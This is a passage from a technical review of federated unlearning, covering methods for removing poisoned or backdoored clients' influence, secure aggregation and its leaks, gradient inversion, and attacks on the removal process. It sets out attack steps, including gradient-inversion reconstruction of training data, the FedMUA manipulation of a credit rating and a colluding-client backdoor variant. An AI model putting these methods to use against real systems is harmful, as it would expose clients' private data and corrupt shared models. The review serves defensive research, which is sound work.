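The experiments used pruning shares of 10 to 12% for IID data and 3 to 6% for non-IID data. These shares were chosen because they worked best in each setting, rather than taken directly from the formula. An operator without malicious test data can't search for the best share this way. Romandini and colleagues report that slightly higher or lower shares make little difference. But in a test with only honest clients, they pruned 30%, twice the maximum that the formula allows with these settings.

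#### How well FedUP works

The tests used 5, 10 or 20 clients, of which between 30% and just under half were malicious. The attackers falsified 10% of their data, either by swapping labels or by adding a small white square as a trigger. The table gives the range across five combinations of clients and attackers. The middle columns show the percentage of malicious data on which the model gave the attackers' answer.

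| Attack and data | Before | After FedUP | Retrained | Recovery rounds | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, photos, IID | 42–60 | 2–5 | 3–5 | 1–2 | 24–67 |
| False labels, photos, non-IID | 23–44 | 4–11 | 4–11 | 1–4 | 32–75 |
| False labels, clothing, IID | 58–73 | 3–8 | 4–6 | 1 | 19–51 |
| False labels, clothing, non-IID | 16–54 | 4–20 | 5–21 | 1–2 | 19–64 |
| Backdoor, photos, IID | 81–93 | 2–4 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 26–46 |
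| Backdoor, photos, non-IID | 73–93 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 1–2 | 23–56 |

Accuracy on ordinary test data never fell by more than two points. FedUP thus comes very close to retraining in a small fraction of the rounds. The paper also proposes an upper limit on recovery rounds, equal to the number of retraining rounds times the pruned share, rounded up. It reports that the limit held in every case, but FedUP exceeded it once. With 20 clients, six of them malicious, and non-IID photos, the limit was 3 rounds (75 × 0.03, rounded up), and FedUP needed 4.

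The result depends on which weights are pruned. Pruning the same share at random left much of the backdoor in place. Pruning the weights that were largest in the malicious models removed it, but recovery then took eight to ten rounds and was sometimes incomplete, because many of those weights also mattered to honest clients. Wei and colleagues' own pruning method selects weights differently, and had to prune about 40% to come close to retraining. At 60% or more, recovery took almost as long as retraining.

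FedUP relies on the attackers behaving maliciously in the last round before the repair, and the tests always triggered the repair in such a round. If the server selects 100 of 10,000 vehicles at random, a known attacker will usually be absent from any given round, so the server would have to keep the last model that attacker sent. A fully learned backdoor could also be hard to find if the attackers no longer need to change the weights behind it and honest clients don't change them either. The paper includes a theorem that FedUP removes the influence of any minority of attackers, but the proof assumes that this influence lies in the weights where attackers and honest clients differ most.

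### NoT: reversing the first layer

In NoT, by Khalil and colleagues, the server multiplies all weights in the first layer by −1, without trying to identify malicious ones, and the remaining clients continue training. Later layers depend on the first layer's output, so they have to change too, and the hope is that they relearn only what the remaining data support. The method needs no training history or server data. In the paper's backdoor test, with one malicious client in ten, the repaired model matched 15.6% of that client's mostly false labels, compared with 15.7% for retraining and 23.2% for continued training without the reversal. NoT used only about a fifth less communication than retraining. Romandini and colleagues found that NoT removed their backdoors but took 5 to 15 rounds to recover on IID data and 12 to 20 on non-IID data, sometimes without regaining full accuracy. In a stricter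 non-IID test in *FedCARE*, by Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), the backdoor still worked 38.6% of the time after NoT, compared with zero after retraining.

### FAUN: subtracting a worst-case update

FAUN, the method of *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, uses each attacker's last ten updates to estimate its malicious influence on the model. It assumes that each attacker pushes the model in a fairly consistent direction, so that the average of those updates, $\bar\Delta_i$, also represents its earlier ones.

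The server then makes this estimate worse on purpose. Using a small clean dataset, it searches for a limited extra change $\delta_i$ that would damage the current model most if the attacker's average update were applied again:

$$\delta_i=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\hat f(\hat w_t+\bar\Delta_i+\delta),$$

where $\hat f$ is the loss on the clean dataset and $\hat w_t$ is the model under repair. In the standard settings, the search takes 30 small steps. The server averages $\bar\Delta_i+\delta_i$ over all attackers and subtracts the result from the model, while also adding the honest clients' new average update. It repeats this for ten rounds, after which the honest clients train normally for another 40.

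The printed equations don't match this description. They set $\delta_i$ to maximize the loss after the combined update is subtracted, and then subtract that same update. An implementer has to reverse one of the signs, or the repair will worsen the damage.

After an untargeted attack, FAUN brought accuracy back to 82.2% on small photos and 89.4% on news articles, both within about two points of retraining. It reduced backdoor success to 1.3% on the photos and 2.7% on the articles. Two rounds of subtraction brought backdoor success on the digits below 10%, and eight brought it below 1%. Backdoor success also stayed below 3% as the share of malicious clients varied, on both IID and non-IID data.

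Clean examples don't reveal a backdoor, so the search for $\delta_i$ finds changes that harm ordinary accuracy. The attackers' own average update therefore probably accounts for most of the method's effect against a backdoor. The experiments vary the number of subtraction rounds but don't test the method without $\delta_i$, so it is unclear how much the search adds.

The amount FAUN subtracts also has little to do with the amount the attackers added. In the standard test, six of 20 clients are malicious, so each training round added about 0.3 times their average update. FAUN subtracts the whole average ten times, as much as about 33 training rounds would have added. In the one-parameter example, even without $\delta_i$, this would push the parameter from 5.60 to almost −12. Ten more rounds of honest training would bring it back to about −0.01. But the second parameter, which controls the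 backdoor and which honest clients don't change, would go from 8 to −52 and stay there. A real network might then avoid the attacker's chosen class whenever the trigger appears, even when that class is correct, and the attack success rate would not show this.

### DPUL: rolling weights back and reconstructing the rest

DPUL, by Zhou and colleagues, starts with the parameters that the malicious client changed unusually strongly in some round. In the standard settings, these are the parameters it changed more than six times as much as the other clients did on average. The server resets each one to its value before that round, which discards all later changes to it, including those from honest clients.

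This rule suits backdoors better than untargeted attacks. In the one-parameter example, the attacker sends +6 in the first round and the honest clients each send −2, so the attacker's change is only three times as large and the server leaves the parameter unchanged. The honest clients don't change the backdoor parameter at all, so any malicious change to it counts as suspicious. Non-IID data could cause false alarms, because honest changes in opposite directions cancel out and make a normal change from one client look large.

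To remove smaller traces, the server trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The inputs are the global models from past rounds, and the targets are the same models after the rollback. The server then feeds in the final model and uses the output as the repaired model. The server splits the parameters into ten slices and trains a separate autoencoder for each. On CIFAR-10, this gave 76% accuracy, compared with 48% for a single autoencoder trained on all the parameters.

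Finally, the server trains the model on a small dataset of its own. It scales each step to the length of the global update recorded in the first round when the model was more accurate than the repaired model is now. The honest clients don't have to take part, and the whole repair was about 12 times as fast as retraining.

Zhou and colleagues ran their backdoor test on four datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy and backdoor success in per cent.

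| Dataset | Poisoned | After rollback | After reconstruction | Full DPUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 / 74.7 | 79.7 / 7.2 | 75.9 / 7.6 | 87.7 / 4.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 81.9 / 54.5 | 70.3 / 4.2 | 64.3 / 9.2 | 83.3 / 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7 / 44.7 | 44.3 / 0.8 | 45.3 / 1.1 | 66.6 / 1.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 69.1 / 30.1 | 51.0 / 0.3 | 56.4 / 0.3 | 70.1 / 0.6 |

After the rollback removed most of the backdoor, the autoencoder did not measurably reduce what remained, and backdoor success rose slightly. The autoencoder may still remove private traces that a backdoor test can't detect. An operator who only wants to remove a backdoor might be able to skip it, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the rollback and server training without it.

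### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what they require from the server and from the honest clients:

| Method | Data on the server | History | Who restores accuracy | Results on non-IID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction with distillation | Unlabelled examples, as many as one client has | One running total per client | Server; no client rounds | Backdoor success below 0.2%, tested on digits only |
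| FedUP | None | All models from the last round | Honest clients, 1 to 5 rounds | Attackers' answer as rare as after retraining, within a point |
| FAUN | Small clean dataset | Updates from the last 10 rounds | Honest clients, 50 rounds including subtraction | Backdoor success below 3% |
| DPUL | Small labelled dataset | Global models and clients' updates from all rounds | Server; no client rounds | Backdoor success 0.6 to 4.2% |

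FAUN uses only the attackers' updates, but the server has to store every client's, as with FedRecover. DPUL needs the longest history. Zhou and colleagues reduce the amount stored by training only small add-on matrices (LoRA) and keeping only the updates to those matrices.

The non-IID results are not directly comparable. All four teams drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller parameter makes the mixes differ more between clients. FedUP and DPUL used 1 and FAUN used 0.5. Wu and colleagues went as low as 0.1, but only on the easy digit task. Li and colleagues' test, in which NoT failed, also used 0.1. It is therefore uncertain how well FedUP, FAUN and DPUL would work on data that uneven.

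For twenty hospitals that can still take part, FedUP is the easiest to try because it needs no server data and little time. If the hospitals are no longer available and the attack was a backdoor, subtraction with distillation needs much less storage than DPUL. After an untargeted attack, FAUN has the best direct evidence of the four. None of the four methods gives a useful bound on the distance to the retrained model. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes a method that certifies removal, but the method first replaces a pretrained network with a linear approximation.

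### When recovery brings the backdoor back

Training with honest clients restores useful knowledge, but it can also move the model back towards its poisoned state. Li and colleagues measured this on small photos with very uneven data. After removing a malicious client's influence, they let the other clients continue with ordinary FedAvg, and the backdoor then worked 45.8% of the time.

They prevented this with two restrictions. The clients trained only the last layer of the network, and the server removed any part of their combined update that pointed back towards the old model. If $v$ is the direction from the repaired last layer to the poisoned one, with length 1, the server replaces the average update $\Delta$ with

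$$\Delta-\max(0,\langle\Delta,v\rangle)\,v.$$

For example, if $v$ is (1, 0) and the clients' average update is (0.3, 0.4), the server applies (0, 0.4). With both restrictions, the backdoor's success rate was zero and accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 80.0% for retraining. Without the server's filter, the backdoor's success rate was 20.7%.

Li and colleagues' removal step requires the malicious client to train in reverse on its own data, which a real attacker is unlikely to do. But the filter needs only the old model and the repaired one, so an operator could try it after FedUP or during FAUN's final rounds. FedUP's published results cover at most five rounds of recovery, so an operator who keeps training for much longer should repeat the backdoor tests afterwards.

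## Storage, privacy and encrypted updates

Nearly all the methods described so far require the server to see each client's update separately, and many require it to store the updates for later. This conflicts with secure aggregation, which protects clients' data by showing the server only the sum of the updates. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that hiding the updates also lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters it likes.

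### How secure aggregation works

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) proposes a protocol in which clients hide their updates with random numbers that cancel out when the updates are added together. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret number, called a mask, for every parameter. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. All calculations use remainders after division by a fixed number, so a masked value looks completely random.

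Suppose three clients have the values 5, 8 and 2 for some parameter, and the fixed number is 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 37, clients 1 and 3 share 62, and clients 2 and 3 share 81.

| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +37 + 62 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | −37 + 81 | 52 |
| 3 | 2 | −62 − 81 | 59 |

The values sent add up to 115, which leaves a remainder of 15, the correct sum.

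If client 3 loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 56 instead of 13, because the masks 62 and 81 no longer cancel. Each client therefore splits the key to its masks into shares beforehand and gives them to the other clients. If enough of them send their shares to the server, it can rebuild the missing client's masks and subtract them.

This creates a new risk if client 3's message is only late, because the server can then remove the masks from 59 and read the 2. In the full protocol, every client therefore adds a second, private mask and distributes shares of that too. For each client, the others help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one, but never both.

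More than half of the clients must respond if the server follows the protocol, and the threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about which clients have dropped out. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the masks as a major bottleneck when there are many clients.

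Suppose client 3 is malicious and uses 70 instead of 2. It sends 27, and the server calculates a sum of 83. The operator may notice that the sum is strange, but 27 looks no more suspicious than 59 did. Without the individual updates, the server can't compute a median or a trust score, or subtract client 3's update later.

The server can still test and save the global model, and it can know who took part in each round. An operator who identifies an attacker in some other way, such as remote attestation, can retrain or go back to a checkpoint. NoT, which flips the sign of the first layer's weights and then continues training, would also work.

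### What an update reveals

Bonawitz and colleagues give an example of why updates need protection. Many language models have parameters for individual words, and these change only if the client's text contains the word. Anyone who sees a phone's update can then list the words its owner recently typed.

Gradient inversion goes further and reconstructs whole training examples. In the most common version, the attacker starts with a guess, calculates the update it would produce and adjusts the guess until that update matches the real one. With some networks, the attacker can calculate an example directly. If a neuron in the first layer responds to only one example $x$ in a batch, the gradient for its weights is $c\,x$ and the gradient for its bias (a constant it adds to its input) is $c$. Dividing the first by the second gives $x$. For instance, gradients of (−0.10, −0.45) and −0.5 give the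 example (0.2, 0.9).

In large batches, few neurons respond to just one example. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that subtracts each recovered example's contribution from the gradients. If a neuron responded to two examples and one has been subtracted, the attacker can then recover the other. From a single update of an honestly trained network, the attack recovered 94 to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 ImageNet photos.

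The attack requires a fully connected first layer, whereas many image classifiers begin with a convolutional one. It also requires the client to take only one training step. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (2024) showed that reconstruction works after one or two local steps but gets worse as the number increases. However, longer local training does not reliably protect text. *SOMP* (2026) reports an attack on GPT-2, a small language model, that recovered film reviews with a word-overlap score of 95% even after clients had made ten passes over their data.

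The risk appears much smaller for modern image models. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) concludes that attackers who refine a guess are unlikely to reconstruct images from well-optimised classifiers and object detectors, even if the batch contains only one image. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software. Their conclusion doesn't cover servers that tamper with the model or attackers who already have a good model of what the clients' data look like.

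They also describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy authority concluded that the local models might expose sensitive information, and the project was not extended. The project used tabular patient data, which Valadi and colleagues did not test. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 tabular records, so healthcare operators should not rely on the reassuring results for images.

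### The cost and risk of an archive

A model with 10 million parameters takes up 40 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and so does each update. Suppose 1,000 clients take part in a training run of 500 rounds, with 100 of them in each round:

| What the server keeps | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | 100 × 500 × 40 MB | 2 TB |
| One running sum per client | 1,000 × 40 MB | 40 GB |
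| The global model from every round | 500 × 40 MB | 20 GB |
| All updates from the last round | 100 × 40 MB | 4 GB |

FAST and FedRecover need the full archive, FedTrident and the method of Wu and colleagues need only running sums, and FedUP needs only the last round. For a group of hospitals, storage is rarely the main obstacle, because two terabytes fit on one ordinary disk. For phones, the full archive would take up 2,000 terabytes at the upper end of the range, with 5,000 devices per round and 10,000 rounds.

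The archive also increases the damage from a break-in. A thief finds at most 100 updates if the server deletes them after each round, but 50,000, or about 50 per client, if it keeps them all. A client's updates reveal more together than separately, because clients keep training on the same data. *AGIC* (2022) describes an attack that combines several updates based on the same examples, and *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes one that reconstructs the same location in many rounds and averages the results.

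Storing a running sum of a client's updates should reveal less than storing each update separately, but it can still expose individual updates. If the client has taken part only once, the sum is that update. A thief with backups from before and after a round can subtract the earlier sum from the later one to recover that round's update.

Even secure aggregation offers limited protection over many rounds. Suppose the three clients, with values of 5, 8 and 2, take part two at a time over three rounds. The server sees 13 for clients 1 and 2, 10 for clients 2 and 3, and 7 for clients 1 and 3. These sums add up to 30 and count each client twice, so the three values total 15. Subtracting 13 reveals client 3's value of 2. This works if the clients' values barely change between rounds, as may happen late in training. So, Güler and colleagues (2021) showed in *Securing Secure Aggregation* that, under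 that assumption, selecting clients at random can expose every client's model after a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of clients.

If the server selects clients in fixed batches, it can isolate only the sum of a batch's updates, but this leaves fewer possible combinations of participants and can slow training. An operator who keeps global models for later repairs should consider the risk of exposing individual clients' updates, because the difference between two successive models is the average update of that round. Saving checkpoints less often or deleting the lists of participants reduces this risk, although the operator may need those lists to find a clean checkpoint.

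### SMTFL: an encrypted archive with shared keys

*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive that the server can't open alone. Clients form new groups of three each round, and the server receives only the sum of each group's updates.

Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 5, 8 and 2, and have agreed with the server on the secret numbers 30, 40 and 50. A splits its 5 into 12 and −7. It sends 12 to C and −7 + 30 = 23 to B. B adds its own value and secret number and sends 71 to C. C adds the 12 from A and its own value and secret number, and sends 135 to the server. The server subtracts the three secret numbers and gets 15.

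The server then tests how the group's update affects the model's accuracy. If accuracy falls by more than a set amount, all three clients lose a point, and if it rises by more than that amount, they gain one. The printed rule deducts a point in both cases, evidently by mistake. The server expels clients whose score falls too low. If a quarter of the clients are malicious, an honest client has at least one malicious partner in about 44% of rounds, so it often loses points unfairly. But an attacker's group contains an attacker in every round, so the attacker's score should fall faster.

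When a group does not clearly improve the model, its members encrypt the values they received from one another and send them to a storage server. Each client has its own key, split into shares among the other 149 clients, and rebuilding it takes 90 shares. After expelling an attacker, the server requests the keys of the clients that worked with the attacker, decrypts the attacker's updates and subtracts them. This removes only the attacker's own updates, so the honest clients' responses to the attack remain in the model.

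In tests with 150 clients, a quarter of them malicious, SMTFL found 95 to 100% of the attackers, depending on the dataset and the score required for expulsion. At the recommended setting, it found all of them and wrongly expelled at most 4.4% of honest clients. Stricter settings raised that figure to as much as 10.6%, and very uneven data also led to more false alarms. The attackers in these tests were malicious in every round and did not plant backdoors, which an accuracy check can miss.

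Zhao and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol but is curious about the clients' data. Two clients that cooperate with the server can work out the third client's update. Zhao and colleagues argue that honest clients would refuse because they would risk exposing their own updates. But a malicious client that invents its updates has no such reason to refuse, and the server that would have to impose the proposed punishment would be colluding with it.

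The keys are a more serious weakness. A client's key decrypts everything that client has stored, including values from honest partners. If a quarter of clients are malicious, about 94% of honest clients will have worked with an attacker within five rounds. Once the server has rebuilt their keys to remove the attackers, it could also decrypt much of the honest clients' history. Using new keys in every round would limit the damage, but the published design gives each client only one key pair.

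### DSFL: two servers that must not cooperate

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) divides each update between two servers. A client with the value 5 might draw the random number 20, then send 5 + 20 = 25 to one server and 5 − 20 = −15 to the other. The average of the two shares is 5, but neither server can recover the value from its own share.

To find attackers, the first server puts the clients into overlapping groups, and the second measures how far each group's average is from the overall average. A client's score is the sum of its groups' distances. The servers use only the updates of the clients whose scores are closest to the median. Clients pay a fee in credits each round, earn credits when the servers use their updates and pay a penalty otherwise. A client that runs out of credits can no longer take part in training.

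The abstract of DSFL says the scheme no longer depends on the two servers not colluding, but its security theorem requires that they don't collude. If the servers compare what they received, they can read every update. DSFL does fix a flaw in LSFL, an earlier design in which one dishonest client could help one server reconstruct everybody's updates.

Another leak remains even if the servers never collude. The second server learns the average of all the clients' updates and the average of the selected clients' updates. If the servers select nine of ten clients, the second server can recover the excluded client's full update by subtracting nine times the second average from ten times the first. The excluded client may be an honest hospital with unusual data.

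With 20% malicious clients, which flipped labels and reversed their updates, DSFL reached 97% accuracy on small photos with IID data and 95% with non-IID data, compared with 53% and 55% for plain averaging. But on photos in 100 classes with IID data, DSFL scored 69% with 10% attackers, while plain averaging scored 55% with no attackers. Filtering out attackers can't explain that difference, so the comparison may not have been fair. DSFL needs little extra computation. A round with ten clients took 56 milliseconds and 1,088 kilobytes of messages, compared with 22 milliseconds and 512 kilobytes for plain averaging.

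DSFL expels attackers but does not remove their past updates. In principle, each of the two servers could keep a running sum of the shares it used from each client. When a client is expelled, the servers could combine only that client's sums and subtract the result, without revealing any other client's history. This would require twice the usual storage, and Herath and colleagues did not test it.

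### Giskard: finding a median by counting

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses no central server. The participants compute an approximate median together by answering a series of yes-or-no questions in encrypted form.

In the earlier example, four honest clients had the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker had 10. Giskard might first count how many clients have a value of at most 2. Four of the five do, so the median is no higher than 2. Only two have a value of at most 1, so the median lies between 1 and 2. Each further count halves the range, which narrows towards 1.1.

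Small, randomly chosen committees add up the answers without seeing any of them. They also check that each answer is 0 or 1, so an attacker can change the count by at most one, however extreme its value. Before revealing a count, the last committee adds random noise to limit what the result discloses about any one participant.

The security proof requires fewer than a quarter of the participants to be malicious and assumes that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol begins. It allows members of a committee to collude, but requires fewer than a quarter of each committee to be malicious. Committees are chosen at random, so if they are large enough, they are extremely unlikely to break this limit.

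This protection requires participants to transfer a very large amount of data. With 10% malicious participants, the busiest participant transfers 392 gigabytes in a system of 1,000 and 1.99 terabytes in a system of a million. These figures are for the median of a single number, calculated in ten steps, and the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For 10 million parameters, 392 gigabytes becomes about 4 million terabytes per round. Giskard needs up to 722 times less communication per participant than a design with a single committee, but it is still far from practical for training a neural network of that size.

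Giskard also has the median's weakness on non-IID data. Touat and colleagues tested its calculation without encryption on 100 participants, 25 of them malicious. Under the attack from *Fall of Empires*, the best accuracy on handwritten digits was 97% when the data were almost IID but only 18% when they were very uneven. On small photos, it fell from 57% to 11%. The attackers in these tests could see every honest update, which Giskard's encryption would prevent.

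Giskard limits each attacker's influence without identifying anyone, so participants cannot use it to decide whom to expel. If they later learn who the attackers were, they would have to retrain or return to an earlier model, because they have no stored updates to subtract.

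## Attacks on the removal procedure

Removing a client's influence changes the model that everyone else uses, so an attacker can do damage by manipulating the removal. In server-ordered removal, the operator decides that a client is malicious and repairs the model without asking the client. In client-requested deletion, a client asks the server to remove the influence of some of its data from the model, for instance because a patient has withdrawn consent. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may oblige the operator to comply.

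A client that can submit removal requests can use them to manipulate the model directly. If only the server can order a removal, attackers have to exploit the detector or use clients that it missed.

### Attackers who take part in the recovery

FedRecover, Crab and FedUP need help from the remaining clients, and some of these may be attackers who behaved honestly during training. In BadUnlearn, an attack that Wang and colleagues presented together with a defence in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, such clients wait until the server has expelled the known attackers and started the recovery. They then try to steer the repaired model back to the poisoned one, $w_T$. Each attacker sends

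$$w_T-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_T)$$

and adjusts the number $\varepsilon$ by trial and error so that the server's combined result comes as close as possible to $w_T$. (The formula treats models and updates as interchangeable, so a real attacker would have to convert one into the other.)

The tests used handwritten digits, with non-IID data spread across 100 clients. The server expelled 20 attackers after training, and 16 of the remaining 80 clients then attacked the recovery. The table shows error rates in per cent after an untargeted attack during training. The last two columns show two versions of the defence, UnlearnGuard, under the same attack.

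| Server's rule | Poisoned model | FedRecover, no attack on recovery | FedRecover under BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard, distance | UnlearnGuard, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 23 | 5 | 24 | 7 | 6 |
| Median | 41 | 11 | 39 | 14 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 20 | 15 | 23 | 14 | 6 |

BadUnlearn practically cancelled FedRecover's repair. With plain averaging, it also kept a backdoor working 98% of the time, compared with 0% when nobody attacked the recovery. Error rates stayed within two points of those in the table even when the attackers knew only their own updates and not the server's rule.

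Repair sometimes made the model worse. With FLAME, a rule that also detects malicious clients, the model had an error rate of 6% despite the attack during training. FedRecover under BadUnlearn raised the error rate to 21%, and even UnlearnGuard raised it to 8 or 9%. An operator should therefore keep the old model and compare the repaired one with it before switching.

### How UnlearnGuard checks a recovery

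UnlearnGuard relies on the updates that the remaining clients sent during training, when the hidden attackers among them were still behaving honestly. The server requests exact gradients in the first five rounds of recovery. After that, it predicts each client's gradient from the stored history, as FedRecover does, and uses the prediction if it passes a check.

Let $\hat g_k(t)$ be the predicted gradient and $g_k(s)$ the gradients that the server stored for client $k$ in round $t$ and the five rounds before it. The distance version accepts the prediction if

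$$\max_s\lVert\hat g_k(t)-g_k(s)\rVert\le\max_{s,s'}\lVert g_k(s)-g_k(s')\rVert.$$

The server therefore accepts a prediction only if it is no further from any stored gradient than the two most distant stored gradients are from each other. Suppose the stored values for one parameter range from 0.9 to 1.3, which makes the limit 0.4. A prediction of 1.15 passes because it is at most 0.25 from any stored value. A prediction of 1.6 fails because it is 0.7 from 0.9, so the server asks the client for an exact gradient instead.

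UnlearnGuard checks the server's predictions but not the clients' answers. When the server asks a hidden attacker for an exact gradient, the attacker can still send a malicious one, so UnlearnGuard protects the model mainly by having the server ask clients for gradients less often.

The server may also ask clients for a gradient when its own prediction is correct. In the worked example of FedRecover, the stored gradients from the first three rounds were 2.00, 2.33 and 2.56, and the correct prediction for round 3 was 0.50. The check would reject this prediction because it is 2.06 below the largest stored value, while the stored values differ from each other by at most 0.56. The stronger the original attack, the more the correct gradients differ from the stored ones, and the more often the server may have to rely on clients it can't trust.

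The direction version compares cosines instead of distances and rescales accepted predictions to the typical length of recent gradients. Its printed condition is

$$\max_s\cos(\hat g_k(t),g_k(s))\le\max_{s,s'}\cos(g_k(s),g_k(s')).$$

A large cosine means that two gradients agree, so this inequality should be reversed. If $s$ and $s'$ may be the same round, the right-hand side is always 1, so every prediction satisfies the condition and the server never contacts the clients after the first five rounds. The condition should instead require the smallest cosine on the left to be at least as large as the smallest on the right. If the experiments used the printed condition, the good results in the last column may come from excluding the clients altogether.

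Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the checks, and the error rate was at most 16% for the distance version and at most 8% for the direction version. Their theorem makes the same assumptions as FedRecover's, including that every malicious client is detected, and the proof also assumes that each exact gradient is honest. These assumptions rule out BadUnlearn, so only experiments on one easy dataset show that UnlearnGuard withstands it. UnlearnGuard also needs as much storage as FedRecover.

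An operator can avoid the problem by choosing a recovery method that needs no clients, such as DPUL or subtraction with distillation. Otherwise, the detector has to keep running during recovery. Full retraining has the same problem, because it uses the clients in every round.

### Deletion requests that change a prediction

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *FedMUA*, give the example of several banks that train a credit-rating model together. One bank wants the model to give a competitor's customer a low rating. It proceeds as follows:

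1. It estimates which of its own training examples most help the model classify that customer correctly.
2. From these, it selects examples that share a label.
3. It prepares a request to unlearn some of their features, chosen so that the altered examples lie close to the customer's data but have a different label.
4. It retrains its local model accordingly and sends the result to the server as its part of the unlearning.

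The attack assumes that the bank knows the target's data and that the server lets the requesting client compute part of the removal. Chen and colleagues say that the attacker does not need to know the global model, but the first step requires the gradients of some model. Every client receives the global model, so this requirement is easy to meet.

The tests of the attack used shopping records, digits and small photos, with two existing unlearning methods, FedEraser and KNOT. With requests covering 0.3% of the data, the attack changed the prediction for 84 to 93% of targets on IID data, depending on the dataset, and 49 to 84% on non-IID data. These figures are averages over both unlearning methods and four aggregation rules. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum gave little protection. The model's overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on average, so an ordinary accuracy test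 would probably not reveal the attack.

The paper's headline figure of 80% success with 0.3% malicious requests understates the attacker's strength, because the threat model defines the 0.3% as a share of the attacker's own training data. Two clients were malicious, out of 20 with FedEraser (10%) and 10 with KNOT (20%). With one attacker among 20 clients, the success rate was just over 60% on photos and 10% on digits. It also fell sharply when there were many more honest clients. On real credit records, the application in the example, the attack succeeded 50 to 60% of the time.

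Malicious clients sent unusually large gradients in the first rounds of unlearning, so in the proposed defence the server looks for outliers and multiplies their gradients by a small number such as 0.1. This reduced the attack's success rate to 35% on shopping records, 15% on digits and 58% on photos. These results are for IID data, where honest clients' gradients are similar in size.

As described, the defence also treats every gradient above the upper quartile as malicious. About a quarter of gradients are above it by definition, so with 20 clients the server would shrink about five even if nobody was attacking. The usual outlier rule flags only values far above the quartile. Stopping the requesting client from computing any part of the removal would be a better protection, but the server would then need another way to remove individual examples it has never seen.

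### Deletion requests that activate a backdoor

*BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a client asks the server to delete data that the client really used in training. The client trains on two sets of images that contain the same trigger. Images in the first set carry the attacker's chosen label, while those in the second carry their correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. The effects of the two sets largely cancel out during training. Once the server has deleted the second set, the backdoor from the first set remains.

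The tests used five clients, one of them malicious, and non-IID data. The table shows the backdoor success rate in per cent.

| Data and network | Before deletion | After FedEraser | After full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network | 24 | 90 | 97 |
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 20 | 69 | 92 |
| Small photos, ResNet-18 | 22 | 91 | 99 |
| Small photos, VGG-16 | 11 | 49 | 91 |

Full retraining, the standard for removal, gives the attacker the strongest backdoor here. FedEraser leaves a weaker one because it removes the second set less completely and so keeps more of its protective effect. Robust aggregation during training did not help either. With the median on small photos, the backdoor worked 7% of the time before the deletion and 96% after it. A deletion request from an honest client did not activate the backdoor.

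The attack depends on the malicious client's other data staying in the model. When a client asks to remove part of its data, an operator could remove everything the client contributed, including the images that plant the backdoor. However, a hospital would then lose its whole contribution whenever one patient withdrew consent.

A client can also ask the server to delete data that it never used. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) cites earlier work in which such requests destroyed the model's accuracy. The server can't check these requests because it has never seen the client's data. Each client could register a cryptographic fingerprint of every example before training, and then be allowed to delete only registered examples. This would not stop BadFU, whose examples are all part of the training data. Another defence, robustFU, reweights updates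 to resist malicious requests, according to *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*.

### Which attacks reach a system like FAST

FAST removes whole clients, and the server decides which ones. It accepts no deletion requests, so FedMUA and BadFU can't attack it in their published form. It also repairs the model without help from clients, so there is no recovery round for BadUnlearn to attack. If the operator later resumes ordinary training, undetected attackers can still poison the model in the usual way. Adding deletion requests to the system would also expose it to attacks through those requests.

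Two clients working together could probably adapt BadFU to server-ordered removal, although Lu and colleagues tested only a single malicious client. Suppose a server averages updates from ten equally weighted clients, and one parameter controls a backdoor. Client A sends +10 for this parameter in every round and client B sends −10, so it stays at 0. After four rounds, B attacks openly and the server expels it. Subtracting B's four averaged contributions of −1 each moves the parameter to +4 and activates A's backdoor. If B's updates also slightly harmed the ordinary task, accuracy would rise with each subtraction, and FAST's accuracy check would approve every one.

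The server still has A's updates in its archive. After expelling a client, the operator can look for other clients whose changes it consistently cancelled. Some will be honest clients that the attacker was working against, so a match justifies a closer look but not an expulsion.

### Triggering removal again and again

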